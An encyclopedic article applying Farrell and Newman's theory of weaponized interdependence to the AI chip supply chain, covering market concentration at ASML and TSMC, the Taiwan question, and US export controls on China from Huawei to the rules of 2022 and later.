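# Weaponized interdependence and chokepoints in the supply chain for AI chips

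## What Farrell and Newman argued in 2019

Weaponized interdependence is a state's use of its authority over the hubs of a global economic network to coerce, exclude or watch others. A hub is a firm or facility that handles far more of the network's exchange than most others do. The political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman introduced the idea in *Weaponized Interdependence* (2019) to explain American power over international banking and the internet. Scholars and officials now apply it widely to AI chips.

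Those chips supply compute, the processing power that developers use to train and run AI models. Export controls are government rules that ban the sale of certain goods, software or know-how abroad, or require a licence for it. In October 2022 the United States used export controls to block China's technology sector from getting advanced AI chips and American equipment, software and components for making chips, as Beaumier and Cartwright recount in *Cross-Network Weaponization in the Semiconductor Supply Chain* (2024). The theory seems to fit because the supply chain for these chips runs through a handful of firms, including ASML in the Netherlands and TSMC in Taiwan.

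### How hubs form

Farrell and Newman argued against a liberal school of international relations. Its best-known figures, Robert Keohane and Joseph Nye, held that global networks make states depend on each other, that the world has many possible hubs, and that lopsided positions tend to even out over time. Farrell and Newman thought that the key networks had instead become more lopsided as they grew.

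Farrell and Newman start from network theory. A network consists of nodes, such as banks or computers, and the ties between them. A node's degree is the number of ties it has. In many real networks, a few nodes have a very high degree and most have a low one. Statisticians disagree about which curve best describes this pattern, but Farrell and Newman's argument depends only on ties being unevenly distributed.

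Several mechanisms can concentrate links in a few nodes. One is preferential attachment, the tendency of newcomers to link to nodes that already have many links. In the best-known model, which the physicists Albert-László Barabási and Réka Albert published in 1999, the chance that a newcomer links to a node is proportional to the number of links the node already has. A node with fifty links is then ten times as likely to gain the next one as a node with five, so small early leads become very large. Network effects are another mechanism. A payment system is worth more to each member the more members it has, and its operator saves money by routing traffic through a centre. Learning by doing favours firms in the middle, which see more and meet more partners, so others connect to them to keep up. Farrell and Newman also mention increasing returns to scale, which push some markets toward one or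 two dominant firms. For chips, scale and learning look like the more plausible causes, because a chip factory does not become more useful to one customer when others use it, at least not as directly as a payment network does.

Once a hub exists, rivals find it hard to displace. A challenger must offer a better service and also get many users to switch at the same time, which helps explain how Facebook has outlasted competitors that intrude less on privacy.

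These hubs can form without anyone planning them. Businesses built them in pursuit of low costs and, where they could get them, monopoly profits. Most of the hubs ended up in rich countries, above all the United States, because Western firms led in innovation during the latest wave of globalization. Governments then found that they could use the hubs as leverage, although they had not built them.

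### Two effects and two conditions

Farrell and Newman describe two ways to exploit control of a network's hubs. The panopticon effect is the power to gather information from what passes through a hub. They name it after Jeremy Bentham's design for a building where a central observer can watch everyone. The chokepoint effect is the power to limit or penalize others' use of the hub. Neither power is new. Before the First World War, British planners could use London's position in trade, finance and insurance to see where strategic goods were going, and they drew up extensive plans to disrupt enemy economies through Britain's near monopoly of the communications on which trade relied.

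To exploit a hub in this way, a state must have jurisdiction over it, either because the hub is on its soil or because its law reaches the owner. The state also needs agencies and statutes that can make the owner hand over data or turn customers away. The US Treasury has such an agency in its Office of Foreign Assets Control, which administers sanctions. The European Union had no equivalent in finance, and its privacy laws restrict what European governments can do with commercial data. A state with jurisdiction over a hub may therefore be able to use only one of the two effects, or neither. Where hubs lie in several countries, those countries may have to act together, which matters a good deal for an industry split between America, Europe and East Asia.

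### Market size, dependence and networks

This idea resembles two older ideas of economic power, that a state with a large market can threaten to shut foreigners out of it and that a state supplying a good can pressure a customer who has no other supplier. Albert Hirschman analysed this kind of leverage in 1945. According to Norrlof (2025), he showed that the dominant side of an unbalanced trade relationship can extract political concessions from the weaker one.

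When a state closes its market to an adversary, or exploits the adversary's direct dependence on it, the pressure runs between two countries. A state that controls a hub can also interrupt dealings between parties who do no business with it. Farrell and Newman argue that if the United States and the EU had been limited to the first two methods, an adversary would have found other financial partners. In *The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence* (2021), which he edited with Farrell and Newman, the political scientist Daniel Drezner defined weaponized interdependence as any situation where an actor can turn its place in an established network into bargaining power over the other members. He added that a country can leave one trading partner more easily than it can leave a whole system.

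Weaponized interdependence is harder to distinguish from bilateral dependence for goods than for payments. When the magazine Japan SPOTLIGHT asked about Japan's reliance on Chinese natural resources, Farrell answered that he and Newman try to separate such asymmetric dependence from weaponized interdependence. They reserve the latter term for a great power's control of a chokepoint, something that others cannot get elsewhere. But the 2019 article also defines bilateral dependence by the lack of a substitute supplier, so the sole maker of a machine fits both descriptions. That firm would be a hub in the network sense because manufacturers everywhere must buy from it, so whoever governs it can affect production and trade among third countries.

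### The evidence from SWIFT and the internet

Farrell and Newman call their evidence a plausibility probe, a first check of whether the theory fits known cases. They chose two networks in which the United States had different tools.

SWIFT, the Society for Worldwide Interbank Financial Telecommunication, carries the messages banks use to instruct each other to make payments. European and American banks set it up in 1973, partly because they feared depending on a system that the future Citibank was building. In 1977, about 500 firms in 22 countries used it. By 2016, it served about 11,000 institutions in more than 200 countries and carried over 6.5 billion messages a year. The European Commission ruled in 1997 that SWIFT held a monopoly and had to admit more kinds of institution, which made even more institutions dependent on it.

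Governments saw that they could learn from SWIFT's records. In 1992 the Financial Action Task Force, an international body against money laundering, asked for access, and SWIFT refused. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, the US Treasury subpoenaed the records. SWIFT could hardly resist, since it kept a mirror copy of its data in Virginia, and American officials secretly used the data to trace terrorist money for years. European politicians protested in public when they learned of this, but the dominant coalition in the EU quietly approved as long as the US shared its findings.

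The chokepoint was used against Iran, where 19 banks and 25 other institutions relied on SWIFT in 2010. In February 2012, a US Senate committee adopted language that would have allowed sanctions on SWIFT. In March, the EU banned messaging services to the Iranian banks on its sanctions list, and SWIFT disconnected them. Regaining access became one of Iran's main aims in the nuclear talks, and the 2015 agreement lifted the measures.

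Farrell and Newman doubted that either the EU or the United States could have done this alone. The EU made decisions too slowly and involved too many people in them, and the United States might have struggled against united European opposition. Their own account of 2018 casts some doubt on that last judgement. The United States left the nuclear agreement and threatened SWIFT again. The EU resisted, but SWIFT still removed key Iranian institutions, while saying publicly that it was protecting the stability of the financial system. A firm's exposure to American penalties could matter more than where it was headquartered.

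Internet traffic is concentrated in a few places, although the network was supposed to have no centre. Roughly 300 cables carry 97 percent of traffic between continents. In 2008 a ship's anchor cut two of them near the Egyptian coast and knocked large parts of the Middle East and South Asia offline. Farrell and Newman cite an estimate that 70 percent of the world's web traffic passes through Northern Virginia. The National Security Agency, which intercepts communications for the US government, made full use of this concentration, and Michael Hayden, one of its former directors, called it "a home game for us". Under a programme called PRISM, the government could compel technology companies to produce records on foreigners. The agency also copied data in bulk from the internet's backbone with the help of companies such as AT&T.

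The United States did not, however, shut its rivals out of the internet. Since the 1990s it had been committed to letting online businesses regulate themselves, so it had few legal means of making Google or Facebook cut anyone off. It also had little desire to, because several administrations believed that an open internet spread democracy and helped American companies. The internet case is weaker evidence for the theory than the SWIFT case, because if the United States lacked both the institutions and the desire to cut rivals off, its restraint is not evidence of which absence was decisive.

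Neither case is a supply chain for physical goods. Farrell and Newman mention supply chains as a likely further example, based on what they call anecdotal evidence, so applying the theory to chips extends it beyond the cases they tested.

### The stated limits, and ZTE

Farrell and Newman give oil as an example of a market with no hub to control, because it has enough sellers and is liquid enough that no one can control it from a single point. Other sectors never became international, and a country that produces most of what it needs has little to fear from being cut off.

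Farrell and Newman also expected that using networks for coercion would drive other states to escape them. States that fear exclusion may withdraw from a network, build another, or look for hubs of their own to use in return. They stay only as long as leaving is worse than staying. Farrell and Newman thought the greatest danger for the United States came from its allies, because West European states already control important nodes or could credibly build alternatives. By 2018 the German foreign minister, Heiko Maas, was discussing separate European payment channels.

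Farrell and Newman discussed chips through the case of ZTE, a Chinese maker of telecommunications equipment. In 2018 the United States barred American companies from supplying it. According to Drezner, American pressure nearly bankrupted ZTE, which the Trump administration had neither foreseen nor intended, and Washington lifted the ban within months. Farrell and Newman observed that the episode appeared to have made Beijing seriously rethink its reliance on foreign chipmakers and its need for factories at home. They granted that this was partly a traditional bilateral vulnerability, but thought that fixing it might require China to rearrange whole networks of interlocking suppliers, with effects far beyond the two countries.

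### Objections and replies

The most common complaint is that people use the term "weaponized interdependence" too broadly. Drezner warned of this in 2021, and Farrell and Newman agreed in *Weaponized Interdependence and Networked Coercion*, the closing chapter of the same volume. They narrowed the idea again by distinguishing traditional sanctions, which deny access to a country's own market, from newer ones, which deny access to the networks that the world economy relies on. Under this definition, neither a tariff nor a refusal to sell a product that others also make counts as weaponized interdependence.

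Gjesvik (2022), in *Private infrastructure in weaponized interdependence*, objected that the theory assumes companies will obey governments. His evidence comes from undersea cables. A consortium of 48 telecommunications providers, many of them wholly or partly state-owned, built the transatlantic cable TAT-14, which went out of service in 2020. Companies such as Google, Facebook and Amazon now pay for many new cables, and they have more power to refuse a government than those providers did. Two networks can therefore look equally centralized on a map but differ greatly in what a state can do with them. Gjesvik notes that Farrell and Newman have acknowledged this gap.

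Beaumier and Cartwright object that an industry is several networks at once. The United States is by far the most central country in chip design, which they measure mainly by patent citations. It would seem to have little leverage if judged only by world trade in assembled chips, where its share in 2019 was 13 percent, against 53 percent for China. A state that is central in one network can threaten firms or governments that control a hub in another and make them act on its behalf. This revises the theory more than it refutes it. Both original conditions remain, but the state's institutions must now be able to reach across borders.

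In *The New Network Literature*, a review of the Drezner volume, Stuster (2021) reports Bruce Jentleson's criticism that Farrell and Newman measure power but pay too little attention to whether the target gives way. Drezner largely conceded the point. Control of a hub makes coercion easier to attempt, because the sender needs fewer allies and other powers find it harder to rescue the target, but it has not changed what makes a target yield. In *Network and Structural Power*, Drezner (2026) found that the United States was coercing more often but its success rate had hardly changed. He blames inflated demands. The talks that led to the 2015 agreement with Iran dealt only with its nuclear programme, but in 2018 the United States made twelve demands, eight of them about other matters.

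Stuster questioned the prediction that overusing a network weakens it. A rising China would probably build alternatives whether or not the United States abused its position, so their appearance is weak evidence that overuse caused them. The alternatives also remain small. Drezner counts 194 direct participants in China's cross-border payment system, while SWIFT has more than 11,500 member institutions. Stuster also thought Farrell and Newman caricatured liberal theory, since Keohane had always treated cooperation as full of conflict. That seems fair about their tone, but Keohane and Nye did expect asymmetries to shrink, and Farrell and Newman disagree with them on that point.

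### Denial and coercion

The chokepoint effect covers both denial, which keeps a rival from having something, and coercion, which threatens a loss, or offers to lift one, to change what the rival does. The SWIFT measures were coercion, at least by the time of the nuclear talks, since Iran made concessions and its banks were reconnected in return. The American chip controls of October 2022 look more like denial, because they work if Chinese developers go without the chips, whether or not Beijing concedes anything.

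Success and failure therefore mean different things for coercion and denial. Drezner's unchanged success rate counts concessions, so it is poor evidence about denial. Coercion fails when the target would rather bear the loss, as he says Iran and North Korea have done for their nuclear programmes, whereas denial fails when the target finds another source or learns to make the thing itself. The two aims also conflict. A government that wants to bargain has to be willing to restore supply once the other side complies. A government set on denial cannot promise that, which gives its target a strong reason to build a replacement.

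## Which steps in making AI chips depend on one supplier

Cutting off a target's supply works only as long as the target cannot buy elsewhere. For AI chips, that depends on the production step, since some steps have one supplier worldwide and others have several.

### From design to data centre

An AI accelerator, the processor that does most of the computation in training and running AI models, begins as a design. The American company Nvidia sells about 86 percent of accelerators. Chip designers use specialized software, mostly from Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens. Nvidia has no chip factories, so it sends its designs to a foundry, a company that manufactures chips for others. For the most advanced chips, that foundry is usually TSMC.

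TSMC makes logic chips, which do the calculating, by building up circuits on silicon wafers layer by layer. It uses lithography machines from ASML to print the circuit patterns with light. SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States make high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory that sit beside the logic chip and feed it data quickly. Advanced packaging then joins logic and memory into a working accelerator. Many accelerators go to the data centres of cloud companies, which rent out computing power.

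The American Enterprise Institute's *The Lithography Loophole* (2026) lists logic fabrication, memory and packaging as the three bottlenecks for China's AI chips, and ranks logic fabrication as the hardest to replicate.

Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, measured concentration across the whole supply chain with the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index (HHI). The HHI is the sum of the squares of all suppliers' market shares in percent. American antitrust agencies treat a market above 1,800 as highly concentrated. Dividing 10,000 by the HHI gives the number of equal-sized firms that would produce the same score.

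| Step | Main suppliers | Leading share | HHI | Equivalent number of equal firms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Design software | Synopsys, Cadence, Siemens | 74% (top three) | 2,030 | 4.9 |
| AI accelerators | Nvidia | 86% | not available | not available |
| EUV lithography | ASML | 100% | 10,000 | 1.0 |
| Leading-edge logic | mainly TSMC | 92% (Taiwan) | not available | not available |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | 57% (top firm) | 4,174 | 2.4 |
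| Advanced packaging | TSMC | 90% | 8,100 | 1.2 |
| Cloud services | Amazon, Microsoft, Google | 63% (top three) | 1,410 | 7.1 |
| Use of frontier models | about a dozen providers | 19% (top firm) | about 1,150 | 8.7 |

The score is the sum of suppliers' squared market shares, so a single supplier scores 100² = 10,000. TSMC's 90 percent of advanced packaging gives 90² = 8,100. Akimitsu leaves out the squares of small suppliers that the market data lump together, but for packaging these would add at most 100 points, the result if one company had the entire remaining 10 percent. For HBM, shares of 57, 22 and 21 percent give 3,249 + 484 + 441 = 4,174.

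Some of these numbers are more reliable than others. Most of the chip figures describe the market in 2025, but the 92 percent for Taiwan comes from a 2021 study. The figure for frontier models (the most capable general AI models) covers one day of traffic in July 2026 on one platform, OpenRouter. Even fairly large errors would not change the overall pattern, since packaging scores about seven times as high as model use.

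### How ASML came to be alone

Lithography uses light to transfer a circuit pattern from a template, called a mask, to a wafer coated with light-sensitive chemicals. The factory repeats this step dozens of times. Finer patterns need shorter wavelengths. The older method, deep ultraviolet (DUV) lithography, uses wavelengths as short as 193 nanometres, while extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography uses a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres.

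EUV light is difficult to produce. *Tracing the Emergence of Extreme Ultraviolet Lithography* (VerWey, 2024) describes how lasers generate it by vaporizing 50,000 droplets of tin every second, each about 30 micrometres wide. Air and glass both absorb EUV light, so the machine must operate in a vacuum and use mirrors instead of lenses. But ASML estimates that a 7-nanometre chip takes only nine EUV lithography steps, compared with 34 using DUV.

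ASML reportedly makes only about 15 percent of the machine itself, and some 5,000 suppliers provide the rest. The light source comes from Cymer, a San Diego company that ASML offered to buy in 2012 for $2.5 billion. According to TechSpot, Cymer's part includes the droplet generator, the system that aims the laser and the mirror that collects the light. The German company Trumpf supplies the laser, and Zeiss, also German, supplies all the optics. ASML's monopoly therefore depends on suppliers that would be very hard to replace.

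Much of the early research on EUV lithography was American and Japanese. In 1986, when researchers at AT&T Bell Laboratories proposed a related technique to the US government, reviewers said chipmakers would never need to print such small features. American national laboratories took up the work anyway. When federal funding for the main programme ended, Intel organized a consortium, EUV LLC, which committed $250 million to the laboratories in 1997.

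Nikon and Canon of Japan were the leading lithography companies of the mid-1990s, but the US government would not let EUV LLC license its technology to Japanese lithography firms. It let ASML join in 1999, after ASML promised to build an American factory and to buy 55 percent of the components for its EUV machines from American suppliers. Nikon had also invested in a rival method that used electron beams, which it dropped in 2005. As costs rose and delays mounted, Canon stopped developing EUV machines by 2009 and Nikon stopped in 2011. ASML was also short of cash by then. In 2012 Intel invested $4 billion in ASML, and Samsung and TSMC invested $1 billion each, in exchange for shares and further EUV research. The first products with EUV-made chips went on sale in 2019.

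This history only partly fits Farrell and Newman's account, in which businesses build hubs without political design. Costs and bad bets removed most competitors, but the US government had also kept the strongest ones away from the best-funded research. VerWey reports that the former head of EUV LLC later blamed that policy for the lack of a competitive market.

In *ASML's Extreme Ultraviolet Lithography and the Limits of Reverse Engineering in China*, Gilli, Gilli and colleagues (2026) find no current alternative to ASML's extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines for making chips at five nanometres and below, which the most advanced accelerators use. They also doubt that a rival could copy a machine just by taking it apart, because much of what ASML knows about making thousands of processes work together comes from years of trial and error and from its relationships with suppliers. The question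 became practical in June 2026, when the US Commerce Department told ASML that it suspected an EUV machine had reached China, which ASML denied.

### Why leading-edge manufacturing gathered at TSMC

In *The Logic of Strategic Assets*, Ding and Dafoe (2021) attribute the small number of chipmakers to high capital and research costs, and to the experience a company needs to keep up with constant technical change. These barriers build on each other because a company that has made one generation of chips is better prepared for the next.

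TSMC's business model probably strengthened this advantage. It makes chips only for other companies, so competing firms can all place orders with it without worrying that it will sell a rival chip. Their combined orders help fill factories in which a single EUV machine reportedly cost $350 million in 2023. They also give TSMC's engineers more wafers to study for the causes of defects. Reducing defects raises the share of chips that work, which attracts more orders.

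Early access to EUV is a weaker explanation. Samsung and Intel also invested in ASML in 2012, and Samsung began shipping chips made with EUV the same year as TSMC.

### Price, access and what the index leaves out

A monopolist can raise its price or refuse to sell. Akimitsu argues from cost theory that refusal is the real threat for many inputs to AI hardware. If an input makes up a share θ of a product's cost, a 1 percent rise in the input's price raises the product's cost by about θ percent.

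China produces about 99 percent of the world's primary gallium. Suppose a chip costs $1,000 to make and contains $1 worth of the metal, so that θ, gallium's share of the cost, is 0.001. If the price of gallium rises tenfold, the chip costs $1,009, an increase of 0.9 percent. If the manufacturer cannot get gallium at all and has no substitute, it cannot make the chip and loses $1,000 of output for lack of a $1 input.

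A factory uses an EUV machine for years. A chipmaker that can no longer buy new ones can keep printing with those it has, provided it can still get parts and repairs, so the ban limits its growth first. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) goes into every accelerator, so a cut-off would stop production as soon as stocks ran out. The HHI, a measure of market concentration, is 10,000 for lithography and 4,174 for memory, but a government can't tell from these figures which cut-off would hurt sooner.

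The score also depends on whether one counts companies or countries. SK Hynix and Samsung, both South Korean, together have about 79 percent of the HBM market, so it scores about 79² + 21² = 6,682 by country. The difference is much greater for frontier model developers, which Akimitsu scores at around 490 by company in 2025 and about 5,500 by country in the first part of 2026.

ASML is Dutch, but its light source comes from California and its mirrors from Germany, so more than one government may be able to stop a sale. Counting suppliers by country therefore does not establish who has authority over them. Applying Farrell and Newman's condition of jurisdiction also requires examining the law.

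### Which steps pass Fishman's tests

In *How to Fight an Economic War* (*Foreign Affairs*, 2026), Edward Fishman, a former US State Department official, proposes a stricter standard than market share alone. He calls something a chokepoint only if it passes three tests. One country, or a group of close allies, must dominate the market, typically with close to 90 percent of it. Buyers must have no substitute in the short term. And the controlling side must be able to hurt its target badly while doing little harm to itself.

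Surgical masks show why substitutes matter. In January 2020 the United States got about three-quarters of its medical masks from China, a share that alone would give an HHI of 5,625, higher than HBM's. But American factories quadrupled their output of N95 masks within a year, so masks were never a chokepoint by Fishman's standard.

He illustrates the test of self-harm with Chinese rare earths. China earned about $3.4 billion from exporting rare-earth elements and magnets in 2024. Researchers at the US Geological Survey estimate that losing 30 percent of the American supply of one of those elements, neodymium, would cut US output by more than $600 billion.

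EUV lithography passes all three tests when the aim is to deny machines to China. ASML is the only supplier, and no substitute exists at the leading edge. Refusing Chinese buyers also costs ASML relatively little if other customers are waiting for machines, as they were when VerWey wrote in 2024.

TSMC has a large enough market share and few enough substitutes to be a chokepoint, but how much a cutoff would hurt TSMC and Taiwan's friends depends on the target. TSMC can turn away a Chinese AI company and sell the capacity to someone else. Cutting off all customers would ruin TSMC and do great damage to Taiwan's friends, above all the United States.

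Neither South Korea nor any single company has close to 90 percent of the market for high-bandwidth memory (HBM). South Korea and the United States together have the entire market, so HBM is a chokepoint only while they cooperate. In cloud services and design software, the top three firms' share is below Fishman's threshold. Fishman treats Nvidia's share of more than 85 percent as an American chokepoint, but developers can get around it to some extent by using more chips that are slower.

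### Hubs or ordinary monopolies

A company can pass Fishman's tests without being a hub. Farrell and Newman describe hubs as points that centralize exchange, but a monopolist may simply sell a product to one buyer after another.

TSMC closely fits the description of a hub in "Weaponized Interdependence." American designs, Dutch machines and Japanese chemicals come together in its factories, and Korean memory bound for an American company's accelerator can pass through its packaging lines. Whoever controls TSMC can therefore interrupt business between third parties, much as a government with power over SWIFT can interrupt payments between foreign banks. TSMC also receives its customers' designs and knows how many wafers each one orders. A government that obtained those records could learn a lot about who is building what, which would be the panopticon effect.

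ASML is better described as a monopoly supplier to a hub than as a hub. It is a hub only in the looser sense that every leading-edge chipmaker has to buy from it. The few companies that make chips needing EUV depend on ASML directly and do not trade with each other through it, which is close to the bilateral dependence that Hirschman described. ASML's influence extends beyond these companies because a foundry without its machines cannot serve its own customers.

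The distinction affects how the leverage could end. Technical difficulty protects ASML, so a country that builds a good EUV machine can use it at once, even if nobody abroad buys one. SWIFT has the further protection that its users would need to switch together, so an alternative to it is of little use until many foreign banks join. TSMC falls between the two. A customer can leave it without waiting for others, but then has to find another factory with enough capacity and adapt its designs to it.

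Ding and Dafoe offer a way to judge a technology's strategic value without deciding whether it belongs to a network. They treat that value as a product:

strategic level = importance × externality × nationalization

Ding and Dafoe treat an asset's strategic value as the product of its importance, externality and nationalization, so an asset with almost none of one has little strategic value. Importance is the asset's economic or military usefulness. Externality refers to costs or benefits that companies and individual military organizations ignore when making their own decisions. Nationalization is the degree to which those effects help one country relative to its rivals. Machine guns matter to an army, but they score low on externality because most countries can easily make or buy them. In a table of examples, Ding and Dafoe simplify by scoring each factor as one or zero, although all three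 vary by degree. Integrated circuits get a one on every factor, while wheat gets a one only for importance. They present the framework as a diagnostic aid.

They identify three reasons why an asset may need a government's attention, and find that all three apply to chips. First, high barriers to entry favour established producers. Second, better chips improve many other industries. Third, buyers depend on so few suppliers that they could be cut off, and no single buyer has enough reason to protect the whole country against that risk.

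Hirschman looked at how much of a country's total trade went to particular partners. Ding and Dafoe look instead at the suppliers of a specific good, and they count natural disasters and political instability as threats to supply, along with deliberate pressure. Their account better explains why a government should worry about depending on TSMC, since an earthquake could cut off supply just as an embargo could. Farrell and Newman better explain how another government could exploit that dependence.

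### Taiwan

An army could seize or wreck TSMC's factories, whereas a government could not take over SWIFT's role by occupying its offices. Farrell and Newman's theory is about who has jurisdiction over a hub, so it is less useful when a conflict might destroy the hub.

TSMC's factories need Dutch machines, German optics, American software and Japanese chemicals to make advanced chips, and those countries could refuse to supply a captured plant. ASML and TSMC have also reportedly developed a way to disable the lithography machines remotely. Mark Liu, then TSMC's chairman, said that "nobody can control TSMC by force". *The Chain of Peace* (Pham and Scholten, 2026) argues that this dependence on foreign suppliers discourages war. If TSMC could make advanced chips from Taiwanese inputs alone, its factories would be worth conquering, as the oil fields of Southeast Asia were for Japan in the Second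 World War. The popular "silicon shield" argument gives a different reason, that both China and the United States would lose too much from a war that stopped TSMC's production.

This is a strong argument against invading Taiwan to get its chip industry. It is weaker if Beijing wants Taiwan for other reasons and would accept losing the factories. Pham and Scholten expect popular support in China for unification to last. They also put the United States' share of the world's high-end AI computing power at about 74 percent and China's at about 15 percent, so losing TSMC's production could well hurt American AI more than Chinese AI. Disabling the machines would keep an invader from using them, but it would also cut off other countries' supply of chips, which might be the invader's aim.

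Dependence can even encourage war. Pham and Scholten cite the political scientist Dale Copeland, who argued that trade keeps the peace only while leaders expect it to continue. Ding and Dafoe note that Japan bought about 80 percent of its oil from the United States before the American embargo of 1941. Japan attacked Pearl Harbor within months of the embargo. Pham and Scholten answer that Japan could gain oil by conquest, but China could not gain a working chip industry that way. They are right about this, but they assume that the attacker wants to make chips.

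Export controls also weaken the deterrent because a threat to cut China off works best if China still has something to lose. Fishman points out that a government hoping to deter an invasion should let China become more dependent and keep the cut-off as a threat, while a government hoping to weaken China's forces should cut it off now. Pham and Scholten think the controls have pushed China to replace foreign suppliers, so a war would hurt it less. They concede that someone who expects a war soon might reasonably prefer the technological lead.

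China could also blockade Taiwan and leave the factories standing. Pham and Scholten reply that other countries would then have good reason to strike at China's chip industry, and that this could deter a blockade if they made the threat clear in advance. The allies would have to act together, but Pham and Scholten themselves say that American tariff threats have strained relations with Europe. None of this has been directly tested. China has not invaded Taiwan, but American military power and the difficulty of a landing could explain that even if TSMC played no part.

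TSMC, Samsung and Intel are all building factories in the United States, where the CHIPS and Science Act provided more than $50 billion for domestic production. TSMC's plants in Arizona spread production across countries without reducing the world's dependence on TSMC. If Taiwan's share of leading-edge manufacturing fell from 92 to 70 percent and the United States had all the rest, the HHI by country would drop from at least 8,464 to 5,800. The HHI by company would stay the same if TSMC owned the new plants.

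Chip factories in the United States would give the American government direct jurisdiction over them and some insurance against a war. The government would also have less to lose if Taiwan fell, which could make it less willing to defend the island. Pham and Scholten nevertheless support a TSMC plant in Arizona, because the rest of the supply chain would remain spread among allies. They oppose rebuilding the whole chain inside the United States. The Arizona plant would provide less insurance if its chips still had to go to Taiwan for packaging, because a blockade would stop them too.

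## Who has the legal power to cut off supply

The US government has power over TSMC's factories in Taiwan as well as its plants in Arizona, and it has stopped sales by the Taiwanese factories. Chris Miller's *Chip War* (2022), a history of the industry, traces the method it used back to 2018. Miller writes that five companies, one Dutch, one Japanese and three Californian, produce most of the tools that advanced chipmaking needs, so a government that can give orders to those five can close a chip factory almost anywhere.

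### Fujian Jinhua and Huawei

Fujian Jinhua was a state-backed Chinese company that planned to make memory chips. The American memory maker Micron accused it of using stolen designs. In October 2018 the US Commerce Department put Jinhua on the Entity List, a list of foreign organizations to which suppliers need a licence to send goods covered by US export rules. Jinhua's Californian toolmakers withdrew their engineers and stopped deliveries, and its production halted within months. The Commerce Department did not need a conviction to list Jinhua, which an American court acquitted in 2024.

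Huawei, the Chinese maker of phones and telecommunications equipment, was a much larger target. The United States put it on the Entity List in May 2019. *Navigating the Chip War* (2023) dates American use of chip chokepoints against China from that month.

When Miller discusses Huawei, he uses Farrell and Newman's term "weaponized interdependence" to describe what American officials had discovered, but he does not try to test the theory. He reports the two scholars' worry that using trade as a weapon would endanger globalization, and a former senior official's remark that weaponized interdependence was a beautiful thing. Beijing barely retaliated over Huawei, and Miller concluded that the United States had the upper hand if countries started cutting each other's supply chains. That conclusion was fair in 2022 but looks weaker after 2025.

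He doubted how far any country could control the industry. Technological independence, he wrote, "was always a pipe dream, even for the United States". In a talk that Carnegie Mellon University summarized in 2026, he said American chip companies still rely on Europe, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan and China for critical links. He also thought a supply chain without American companies was unrealistic for China, partly because US export rules apply so far beyond US borders.

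### How American law reached a Taiwanese factory

The 2019 listing left a large gap. It covered goods made in the United States, but it covered foreign-made goods only if controlled American parts made up more than 25 percent of their value. The chips that TSMC made in Taiwan to Huawei's designs fell below that threshold, so TSMC kept shipping them to Huawei.

The Commerce Department closed the gap with the foreign direct product rule, which extends export controls to goods made abroad with US technology. The rule dates from 1959. In its older form it mostly concerned goods made directly from sensitive American know-how, but in May 2020 the department wrote a version for Huawei that looked at the factory's equipment as well. For a phone processor, it worked like this:

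1. Huawei's design arm, HiSilicon, designs the processor in China and orders it from TSMC.
2. TSMC makes it in Taiwan, on production lines that include American machines, or machines built from American technology.
3. The rule therefore treats the processor as a product of American technology, even if it contains no American part.
4. TSMC knows that the processor is for Huawei, which is on the Entity List.
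5. TSMC needs a licence from Washington to ship it, and Washington will usually refuse.

TSMC stopped taking Huawei's orders at once and shipped the last chips by mid-September. Huawei had provided about 14 percent of TSMC's revenue in 2019. In August 2020 the department extended the rule to chips that other companies had designed, because Huawei could otherwise have bought a standard processor from a supplier such as Taiwan's MediaTek.

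American officials cannot inspect a factory in Taiwan without permission, but Washington could enforce the rule by cutting off the American machines, spare parts and software that TSMC's factories need every week. This is the cross-border reach that Beaumier and Cartwright describe. They add that a state without legal authority over a hub must rely on diplomacy. In the oil trade, for example, the United States can organize an embargo only by persuading other sellers to join, although its control over dollar payments gives it a way to act without them.

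### The controls of October 2022

The rules for Jinhua and Huawei applied to named companies, but on October 7, 2022, the Commerce Department restricted whole classes of technology for all of China. It required licences for the most powerful AI chips and for chips going into Chinese supercomputers. It also required licences for American equipment going to Chinese factories that made logic chips at 14 or 16 nanometres and below, or memory chips beyond set limits. New versions of the foreign direct product rule applied the chip controls to factories abroad.

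The department also required American citizens and permanent residents to get a licence before helping the restricted factories, wherever they worked and whoever employed them. ASML told its American staff to stop serving customers in China.

The 2022 rule restricted an AI chip only if it had a processing score of at least 4,800 and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. The processing score is the number of operations per second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers involved. Nvidia's A100 met both thresholds. It performs 312 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, for a score of 312 × 16 = 4,992, and exchanges data at 600 gigabytes per second. Nvidia responded with the A800, which had the same processing score but exchanged data at 400 gigabytes per second, so Nvidia could keep selling to China.

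In October 2023 the department dropped the data-exchange test, so the rule now covered the A800. It also added a test of density, the score divided by the chip's area in square millimetres, so that buyers could not assemble the same power from many small chips. A chip with a score of 2,400 and an area of 400 square millimetres is under the 4,800 limit, but its density of 6 is above the new threshold of 5.92. The rule also covered the foreign operations of companies headquartered in China.

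The Commerce Department extended its export controls to high-bandwidth memory in December 2024. The foreign direct product rule let Washington restrict sales by SK Hynix and Samsung without a matching South Korean law, so American control over this step depends less on Seoul's agreement than one would expect from the market shares. On September 29, 2025, the department extended its lists to the affiliates of listed companies, but it suspended this extension within weeks as part of a truce with Beijing. In November 2026 it turned to Chinese companies' remote use of chips in foreign data centres.

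### ASML and the Dutch licence

ASML builds its machines in the Netherlands, so the Dutch government decides first whether ASML can export them. In 2019, under heavy American pressure, the government blocked the first sale of an EUV machine to China at the last minute, according to IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026).

DUV machines took longer to restrict. In September 2023 the Netherlands began to require licences for ASML's better immersion DUV models. A month later, the United States claimed authority over two older models bound for advanced Chinese factories by lowering the permitted share of American content for those sales from 25 percent to zero. The Dutch government introduced its own licence requirement for the two models in September 2024, so ASML could apply in The Hague instead of Washington. The Dutch kept the final decision on these sales, but under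 a restriction the United States had chosen.

IO+ reports that Chinese manufacturers still bought more than $13 billion worth of DUV equipment between 2024 and early 2026, and that Chinese factories now run more than 300 DUV machines. The factories use these machines to make advanced chips, including Huawei's AI chips, by exposing each wafer several times, which costs more and causes more defects.

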